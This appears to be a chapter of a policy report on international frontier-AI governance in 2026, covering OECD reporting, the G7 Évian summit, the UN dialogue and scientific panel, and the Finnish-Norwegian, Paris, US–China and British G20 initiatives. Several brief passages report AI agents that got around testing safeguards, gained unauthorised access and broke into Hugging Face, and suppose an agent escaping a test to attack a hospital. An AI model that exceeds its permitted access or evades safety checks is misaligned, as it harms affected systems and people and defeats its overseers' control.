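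Because organisations answer a shared list of questions, their reports should be easier to compare than the safety frameworks from Seoul, which each company organised in its own way. The shared list does not ensure that the answers are equally complete. Two companies can both say that they test for biological risks when one runs laboratory studies and the other asks its model a few questions. Version 2.0 has different questions for model developers, application developers and users of AI, which is sensible because a retailer, for example, has no model weights to protect. As a result, only reports from organisations in the same role are directly comparable.

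A company that does not report is missing from the OECD's website, but it pays no fine and no regulator asks why. The incentive to join is weakest for companies with the most to hide, though a customer or journalist could notice their absence. Some companies may find reporting useful in itself. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* says participants described several internal benefits.

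### What the G7 did at Évian

The Évian summit took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, days after the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took the models offline in response, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The other leaders therefore came to Évian worried about losing access to American AI as well as about its dangers. They had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models.

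G7 leaders made their written requests about frontier AI in a statement on economic growth, the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, and asked the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which brings together financial authorities, to share more information "as appropriate". Both requests name who should act, but neither has a deadline or a checkable result. In the same statement, the leaders called on the OECD and the International Monetary Fund to monitor and report on how domestic policies contribute to global economic imbalances, but they made no similar request about AI.

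In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026), Macron called GPAI an "initial structure" and said governments now had to go further. He said that democracies would build a platform for common standards on frontier models, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work.

| Subject | Who was to act | Deadline | What had followed by late October |
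|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI and finance | Finance ministers, central bank governors and the Cyber Expert Group | None | Finance ministers agreed to hold exercises simulating AI cyberattacks |
| Common standards for frontier models | Ministers, according to Macron | September | An online meeting on 20 October, with a new high-level group as one option |
| Children's safety online | Digital ministers | Assess progress by the end of 2026 | Discussion at the same meeting, and a French proposal for scientific cooperation |

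The deadline on children's safety comes from the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), which also supports "common standards" for assessing AI models. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) presents these standards as part of a general agreement to cooperate on AI. In the leaders' call, however, the standards are for measuring AI's effect on minors' safety, and the leaders did not promise common tests for frontier models.

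The finance officials produced the clearest result. The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* reports that Japan's finance minister announced the exercises in October. But according to HM Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), the Cyber Expert Group had already run a similar exercise on 18 May, a month before Évian, and adopted a plan to hold them more often. Officials might well have added frontier AI to the next one without being asked.

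Progress on common standards was slower. Canada's AI minister discussed a possible safety organisation with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), but the digital ministers did not meet as a group until 20 October. In May they had agreed to keep discussing a shared understanding of how to assess AI risks. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that in October they agreed to consider common methods for assessing them.

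The high-level group would coordinate four existing G7 groups, which deal separately with digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. This division created a new coordination problem, because a serious incident with a frontier model could involve all four. The ministers' meeting produced only a statement in which the French chair mentioned the high-level group as an option.

The G7's compliance scores are much more favorable. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton 2026) reports 74% compliance with the G7's AI and quantum commitments, and 91% with the AI, quantum and digital commitments made at Kananaskis in 2025. According to Bitter, digital subjects made up 47% of all commitments at that summit, so having many digital commitments evidently did not prevent a high score. But if researchers score the Évian requests, members could do well just by holding the discussions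 that leaders asked for.

### How much the OECD explains

The OECD's staff probably helped the Hiroshima Process to last. The reporting continued as the G7 presidency passed from Japan to Italy, Canada and France. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that leaders at Évian did not mention the process in any of their texts. The OECD still went on collecting reports. By contrast, the safety frameworks promised at Seoul were dropped from the programme as soon as a new host had other priorities.

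However, the OECD had help from Japan, which has kept promoting the process since 2023, and from France, which recruited dozens of organisations in 2026. Without such sponsors, companies might have gradually stopped updating their answers even if the OECD had kept the website open.

Relying on the OECD also affects who takes part. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, and was never in GPAI. Japan has tried to widen support through a Friends Group, which had 69 countries and the European Union by August 2026, far more members than the OECD. But 春夏冬 observes that a larger group will not by itself produce more reporting.

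The OECD's usual methods are a weaker explanation for the system's lack of force, since the OECD also houses the secretariats of two bodies with tougher processes. The Financial Action Task Force keeps a grey list, and a forum with more than 160 members reviews national tax laws. Powerful governments wanted these tougher processes and put pressure on countries that stayed out. For AI, the G7 asked only for monitoring of voluntary adoption.

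The G7 could ask the OECD to check companies' answers, or to publish a list of frontier developers that have not reported. The list would cost almost nothing to produce. Either step would probably need American support, since the G7 and the OECD both work largely by consensus and most of the companies concerned are American.

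## The United Nations dialogue and scientific panel

China and most poorer countries belong to the United Nations but not to the G7 or the OECD. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where a new UN panel of scientists presented a report. The dialogue and the panel have a wide agenda and the widest possible membership, and so far they have done most of what the UN General Assembly asked of them. But the Assembly asked them to discuss and inform, not to make governments keep their promises about AI.

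### What the General Assembly allows

In September 2024, UN members agreed to create the dialogue and the panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, a text on digital cooperation. They settled the details almost a year later in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which they adopted without a vote. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI, an awkward boundary for frontier systems because an army and a hospital can use the same model.

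The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN secretary-general invites applications and recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any interests that might affect their independence. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first panel, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

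Each year the Panel writes a summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and it can add shorter briefs. The summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that negotiators added "non-prescriptive" in June 2025. The Panel can therefore report that models are getting better at hacking, but it cannot tell governments to license them. Governments do not have to approve the Panel's text, whereas they must agree the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

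The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The resolution lists seven subjects for it, including safety, human rights, open-source software and the compatibility of different countries' rules. None is specific to frontier AI. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary, which governments neither vote on nor sign.

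The resolution's most ambitious planned result is due in 2027. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact that September, when the General Assembly can also decide whether to continue the Dialogue. UN staff must support the Dialogue and the scientific panel from existing budgets and voluntary donations.

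### The first session in Geneva

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations came from 163 countries and that more than 60 ministers attended. The sessions covered four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

Before the dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, computers and institutions to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first.

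Governments differed on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Japan, Turkey, and the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries) did not mention human rights in their statements. The statements also contained little on which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace.

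#### The United States and China

The United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote, but a month later it was alone in criticising the Dialogue at its launch in New York, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The government still sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, to Geneva, where she spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty.

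China has been much more supportive of the two bodies. At the New York launch, its deputy foreign minister called them "important platforms" for building consensus, in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025). China risks little by supporting them, since neither can inspect a Chinese developer or discuss military AI. China is also setting up its own AI organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai less than two weeks after the Geneva meeting.

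#### The outcome document

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as getting access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
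- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring existing efforts together.

None of the four areas of agreement would count as a commitment under the Toronto group's rules, because no government promises to do anything. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil-society groups wanted the summary to include prohibitions on, among other things, social scoring and AI that worsens biological or nuclear threats. The four areas include no such prohibition.

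Speakers in Geneva made some proposals that could be checked if governments adopted them. António Guterres, the secretary-general, wanted all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. This target is measurable and has a deadline, but the UN does not own the data centres. Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes as shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages. Most of this is technical work that governments could do without agreeing about human rights or trusting each other much.

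### The Panel's first report

The Panel wrote its preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and released it shortly before the Geneva meeting. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to jobs, democracy and child safety. In its findings on frontier AI, the Panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to the UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control agents lagged behind. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has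 about 15%.

The Panel also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument around the world and found that most governance is voluntary and takes place inside companies. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The Panel planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, and began publishing briefs in the autumn.

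### Two scientific reports

Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which governments launched at Bletchley. The two projects overlap but differ in several ways:

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them | Opportunities, risks and effects of all non-military AI |
| Authors | About 100 experts, led by Bengio | 40 members, co-chaired by Bengio and Ressa |
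| Speed | Interim report about six months after Bletchley, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and two short updates in between | Preliminary report ten months after the founding resolution, then one report a year plus briefs |
| Government backing | About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers, and Britain provides the staff | The General Assembly sets the terms and appoints the members |

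The Safety Report has had more time to go into detail and can concentrate on the most capable systems. The Panel has a better claim to speak to every government, including those that would distrust a report run from London, though neither it nor the Safety Report recommends policies.

In 2024, before the Panel existed, researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University proposed that the UN assess AI broadly and involve all its members, while a separate group of independent scientists concentrated on the risks of advanced AI. The present arrangement looks a lot like this. The Panel's planned briefs on child safety and the environment fit it well, because neither topic is a main subject of the Safety Report.

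The Panel's annual report fits the division less well, since it covers many of the same risks from frontier AI. Experts at a discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised in July noticed how similar the two reports' lists were. Both cover jobs, biological risks, deepfakes and cyberattacks. Some duplication is useful if it brings the evidence to governments that would not otherwise read it. But agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they share a leader and review much of the same research.

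### The Security Council and the next Dialogue

The Dialogue does not cover military AI, which is left to other parts of the UN. The Security Council, which met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, can deal with any threat to peace and make decisions that bind every UN member. Its powers are therefore much stronger than the Dialogue's, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a decision. The experts at the July discussion had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving openly available models.

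The Dialogue has kept to its own timetable since then. On 16 October the General Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their predecessors reported that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The article suggests using the Panel's findings to guide the consultations. That might narrow disagreements about facts, but many are about who should have power over AI.

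### Whether a universal forum can follow through

The UN has a reputation for talk without action. Annalena Baerbock, who was president of the General Assembly at the time, said in Geneva that getting 193 countries to agree was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. Its record on AI so far is better than that suggests:

| Task | Who had to act | Result |
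|---|---|---|
| Set up the Panel and the Dialogue (agreed in 2024) | General Assembly | Resolution adopted in August 2025 |
| Hold a Dialogue in Geneva in 2026 | Co-chairs and UN staff | Held in July |
| Present a scientific report there | The Panel | Preliminary report presented |
| List the UN's AI training and fellowships and report to the Dialogue (agreed in December 2025) | UN agencies | Online directory launched in Geneva |
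| Agree common understandings on priorities | Governments | Due in 2027 |

The UN completed the first four tasks roughly on time. But its own staff and appointed experts did most of the work, and no government had to change a law or restrain a company. These were shallow commitments, in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties. Only the last task requires governments to settle a disagreement, and even then they only have to reach an understanding, not take action.

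The directory also shows how little the UN knows about its own results. A UNESCO official told the Dialogue that UN bodies had 623 capacity-building initiatives on AI, of which only 87 involved more than one body, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. She added that the agencies produced many tools and research papers, but comparatively little training or reporting on outcomes. A government seeking help can now find the projects more easily but may not be able to tell which ones worked.

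Wide membership does not by itself prevent follow-through on harder promises. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has 193 members, and its inspectors have overseen the destruction of huge stockpiles. Its subject is much narrower than the Dialogue's, but it also has binding obligations, a budget and permanent staff. The Dialogue has none of these, so its record cannot show whether a broad agenda would stop a better-equipped forum from enforcing its promises.

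PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) compares the present with 1953, when two rival powers dominated nuclear technology and international oversight looked impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency was operating four years later. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because an AI inspectorate, which some 2026 proposals would place under the UN, would have to begin with the two leading powers. The agency's inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them, and they have never had a general right to inspect American or Russian weapons programmes.

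#### What legitimacy and information are worth

Many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue value it for its legitimacy, because the UN is the only place where every country can help shape the rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. Enforcement is not the main reason most supporters value it. Most countries had little part in writing the Financial Action Task Force's standards, but pressure from foreign banks gives them a strong reason to comply. AI standards have no equivalent pressure behind them, so countries' consent probably matters more.

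The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusiveness that gives the forum legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. Chatham House thinks the UN could address this with a "Dialogue of Dialogues", an idea from the Geneva meeting. Smaller groups of countries would do the detailed work, and the UN would connect them. Chatham House does not expect this to bind the United States or China, but thinks it could help other countries make their rules compatible.

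EJIL: Talk! identifies universal access to AI as a recurring theme in the Geneva statements, one that fits the UN's development work and could produce some commitments. Such a commitment would need a provider, an amount (such as a number of training places or hours of computing time) and a date (such as the end of 2028). Rich governments would have to pay for it, and the Dialogue cannot make them.

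Incident reporting might be easier. The OECD is already developing a common format, and Costa Rica's proposal includes compatible reports. The Dialogue could ask countries outside the OECD to help revise the format and then to use it, while the OECD's staff collect the reports. Anyone could check a year later which governments had submitted reports.

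## The 2026 proposals for a frontier-AI body

In late 2026, governments began four initiatives on frontier AI outside the UN Dialogue. Finland and Norway led a call for a new international institution. France persuaded several governments and companies to sign a declaration on safety. The United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and Britain promised to seek an agreement through the G20. All four focus on the most capable systems, but the United States and China have signed neither the Finnish-Norwegian text nor the French one.

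AI agents reached outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, most famously when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he was also responding to concerns from people at AI companies, according to A News. Three of the initiatives began between 20 and 22 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly.

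| | Call for Control | Paris Call | US–China channel | British G20 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Testing and control of frontier models | Evaluation, accountability and incident reporting | Serious AI incidents | Principles and standards for safe AI |
| Backers | 20 countries and the European Commission | Six governments and ten companies at first | The two governments | Britain, so far |
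| Notable absentees | US, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | US, China, Google, Meta | All other countries | No text to sign yet |
| Who must act | Companies, governments and UN members in general | Policymakers, developers and researchers in general | Senior officials on both sides | G20 leaders |
| Deadline | None | None | Another exchange by November 2026 | Summit in November 2027 |
| Check on follow-through | None | None | None announced | Not yet settled |
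| Existing organisations | Build on UN and other mechanisms | Use the network of AI safety institutes | Direct contact between officials | Use the G20 |

### The Call for Control

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. They want companies to test models before deployment and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluations. They also want UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

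Suppose governments set a threshold for models that can break into a well-defended network without human help, and a developer's tests suggest that its new model can do this. The institution would help verify the result and then call governments together to decide what to do. But the signatories did not propose any thresholds, choose who would run the tests, or give the meeting power to delay a release. Governments would have to negotiate the details, and the text is not binding (Hindustan Times, 2026).

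The request for "mandatory" testing is also weaker than it looks, because it is addressed to companies, and a company can make a test mandatory only for itself. Governments could require tests, but the signatories did not promise to do so. They could satisfy the request to "explore" an institution by holding a meeting about it. Under the Toronto group's rules, the text probably contains few or no commitments, since it mostly asks others to act.

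Twenty-two leaders signed, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea of an institution.

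#### How far the atomic-agency comparison holds

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also sets standards and checks what countries are doing. The IAEA's board can report countries to the UN Security Council for breaking their obligations. But AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material, and the countries that most need inspecting are not the same ones.

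The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh the material in a country's stores and compare it with the country's records. AI capabilities have no equivalent unit, and the safety institutes have found that small differences in method can change a test result. Counting copies of a model at the developer's site would not reveal a theft, because a thief who copies the model leaves the original in place. An AI agency could more easily count specialised chips and large data centres, but this would measure a developer's computing power, not what its models could do.

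Unlike the IAEA, an AI agency would have to start by inspecting the leading powers, and it would have little to offer them in return. The IAEA can offer help with nuclear power, but the United States and China already have the most capable AI. The Call would give poorer countries help evaluating models, which is useful but not the same as access to the models.

The IAEA was also slow to acquire its main job. It opened in 1957, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires most of its inspections, took effect only in 1970. Frontier AI could change completely in that amount of time. The comparison is more useful for identifying functions an AI institution might need than for estimating how quickly governments could create one.

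### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of whom joined by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) presents the meeting as a continuation of the talks at the G7 summit in Évian. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security contains more promises than the Call for Control but no new institution.

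| Subject | What signatories promised | What would show follow-through |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing and managing risks, with non-sensitive results in a standard format and a shared public repository | A working repository with comparable results |
| Accountability | Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build ways to shut down models under their control | Published disclosures, and an independent test of the shutdown mechanism |
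| Incident reporting | Governments and companies will share information and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | Reports that use the same categories |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks | An open channel with legal protection for those who use it |

The developers' promise about shutdown mechanisms is unusually specific, covering training and internal use as well as public release. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. But a company can install a shutdown mechanism without promising when to use it, and the Paris text has no equivalent of the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that remains too risky. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the companies did not agree on shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI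 safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

The promise on outside testing commits developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. A company that already lets a government institute test some of its models might not have to change anything.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), reproduced in full by the Government of the Netherlands, sets no timetable for any of these promises and assigns nobody to build the repository. The signatories recognise that the network of AI safety institutes could help make results comparable, but without instructing the institutes to do so or offering money.

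#### Who signed in Paris

The first six governments to sign were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). All except France had signed the Call for Control seven weeks earlier. The Dutch government's list, dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Leaders from these three countries attended the meeting, so the countries may have signed late, or the Dutch government may have counted participants as signatories.

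The Canadian list has ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

The published versions also differ on verification. The Dutch and French versions list it among the areas where participants agreed they urgently needed results, while the Canadian version leaves it out. The difference has little practical effect because none of the promises in the full text is specifically about verification, but it is awkward in a text meant to help governments adopt common standards.

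Some signatories may want those standards to be limited. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchanges but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). If countries shared test results without agreeing on how to respond to them, the promised framework would be easier to create but less useful for stopping a dangerous release.

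### The US–China incident channel

Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The system would cover incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

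If an agent escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered the attack. A working channel would let Washington explain quickly that the attack was an accident and share what the company knew about stopping the agent. Both countries would benefit, and neither would have to let the other inspect its developers.

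Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel when they met in Washington later that week, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also began a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

The channel was still not operating in mid-November. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two governments were relying mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact may be enough in a slow-moving crisis, but in a fast one officials would have to find the right person and decide what they were allowed to disclose while the attack continued.

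#### What the leaders settled in Shenzhen

Before the November meeting, Bessent said the two sides would use it to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

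The governments did not put the agreement in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also did not define a major operation or say how much a person would have to do, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds is technically involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

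Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither Bessent nor the Chinese government said that the incident channel had opened.

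The Shenzhen meeting produced an oral understanding about military AI, but the original, narrower task remained unfinished. The channel has only two members and one job, so a large membership or a crowded agenda cannot easily explain the delay. The two governments may have needed more time, since the proposal was only about two months old. They were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

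### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the UN on 22 September that he would make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wants members to agree on "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*, 2026). He presented Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

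The plan was slightly more definite by 30 November. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that his principles covered control, transparency, independent verification and making the most of AI's benefits, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and says it would include human intervention and incident reporting.

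The G20 gives Burnham an advantage that the sponsors of the Call for Control lacked, because it includes all six notable absentees from that text and its leaders already have a date to meet. But only six of its 21 members signed the Call: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa, Turkey and, through the Commission, the European Union. Burnham would have to persuade governments that have not yet supported an international institution, and a G20 declaration normally needs every member's agreement.

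Burnham points to the small working groups that the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas* (2026). The groups agreed on principles for each country to carry out, and Burnham says the method worked. A similar group on frontier AI could keep a narrow agenda inside a broad forum. But it would lack the national regulators that carried out the financial reforms, and the G20's previous promises on AI have been easy to keep.

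The compact's subject may not stay narrow, either. Burnham has talked about using AI to treat cancer, improve education and support economic growth. These benefits could attract countries without frontier developers, but leaders could also fill the compact with easy promises and leave verification vague.

Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until November 2027, but the British government intends to seek an international agreement before introducing dedicated domestic AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If G20 talks stall, British rules could be late too. Passing them first might also make Burnham's proposals more credible, because other governments could see what he was asking them to accept.

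Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements on the British side as obstacles to the plan. It also raises the possibility of a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could agree on stronger rules than the whole G20 could, but if the United States and China stayed out, Burnham would have much the same problem as Støre and Stubb.

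### Scope or national interest

A broad mandate does not easily explain why the two leading AI powers are absent from the Call for Control, because the text is almost entirely about frontier AI, as is the Paris Call. Both powers had signed the much broader New Delhi declaration in February, which required almost nothing of them.

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States also signed a narrower AI agreement, a declaration on supply chains in which it and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA reports that Britain, Japan and India joined, although none had signed the Call for Control. The American government therefore seems willing to sign both broad texts that require little of it and narrower ones that protect its lead.

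An institution that verified frontier models would probably spend most of its time on American and Chinese developers. Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but that he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". These statements leave room for a deal with China, but much less for an institution that answers to the whole UN.

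There is less evidence about China. ABC Color does not list it among the governments attending the Paris meeting, so it may not have had the chance to negotiate the text. The reasons for other absences probably differ too. Britain and France, for example, were promoting their own initiatives, and both say they want international standards.

National interest also helps explain why the signatories could ask for so much. Most of them have no leading frontier developer, so verification would place little burden on them. Iceland, for example, can support inspections of the most capable models without risking delays to a model of its own. If the United States and China had helped write the Call, they might have signed it, but probably only after weakening the request for an institution.

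The scope of the talks may still affect what the United States and China can agree on between themselves. Leaving out chip controls probably made the incident channel easier to accept, but it also removed a subject on which they could bargain. China objected when the United States tightened access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and might in theory accept some outside checks on its developers in return for looser controls. The United States would then have to give up part of an advantage it considers essential, so a broader negotiation could also collapse, ending the incident channel too.

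## How existing organisations should shape a frontier-AI forum

The UN, the OECD, the G7, the AI summits and the network of safety institutes already deal with parts of frontier AI, so the institution that Støre and Stubb proposed would overlap with them. Researchers disagree about how much harm overlap does. It can waste effort and let governments choose the body with the weakest requirements. But it can provide a backup when one body stalls, and overlapping bodies sometimes learn to specialise. A new forum would probably do best to take on only the few tasks that existing bodies cannot do well.

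### What overlap does

Overlapping forums waste effort. Google, for example, has made separate promises about AI risk in Seoul, under the G7's code and at the White House, each with its own wording and reporting arrangements. Small governments have a harder time. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a UN advisory body that found hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and sets of principles. Yet only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot follow a dozen forums, so each new one may leave it with less influence.

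Overlap also allows forum shopping, which means taking an issue to the body most likely to give the desired answer. Suppose one organisation is drafting a rule requiring outsiders to test every frontier model before release. A government that dislikes the rule can argue that the subject belongs in a second organisation and propose voluntary testing there. Forum shopping can strengthen rules too, as it did when the main patent-producing countries moved intellectual property to the World Trade Organization.

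#### Lessons from climate change

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, argue that a regime complex, a set of fairly narrow, loosely linked arrangements on the same subject with no overall authority, can work better than any single body governments are likely to agree on. They expect one comprehensive institution to form only when nearly all the most powerful countries want much the same thing across a broad subject. On climate change, countries' interests and capabilities differed too much for that.

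Some evidence shows one body making progress where another had stalled. The World Bank kept organising a fund to reduce deforestation while UN talks on the subject were stuck. Some studies found that the Montreal Protocol, which was designed to protect the ozone layer, had done more to limit warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty of the time.

Small clubs of countries had a more mixed record. The United States under George W. Bush started a six-country partnership on clean technology, but parts of his administration opposed any climate policy, so other countries doubted what the United States offered. Keohane and Victor also count the G20's 2009 promise on fossil-fuel subsidies as progress. They wrote within months of the promise, and the record subsidies of 2022 make their assessment look too favourable.

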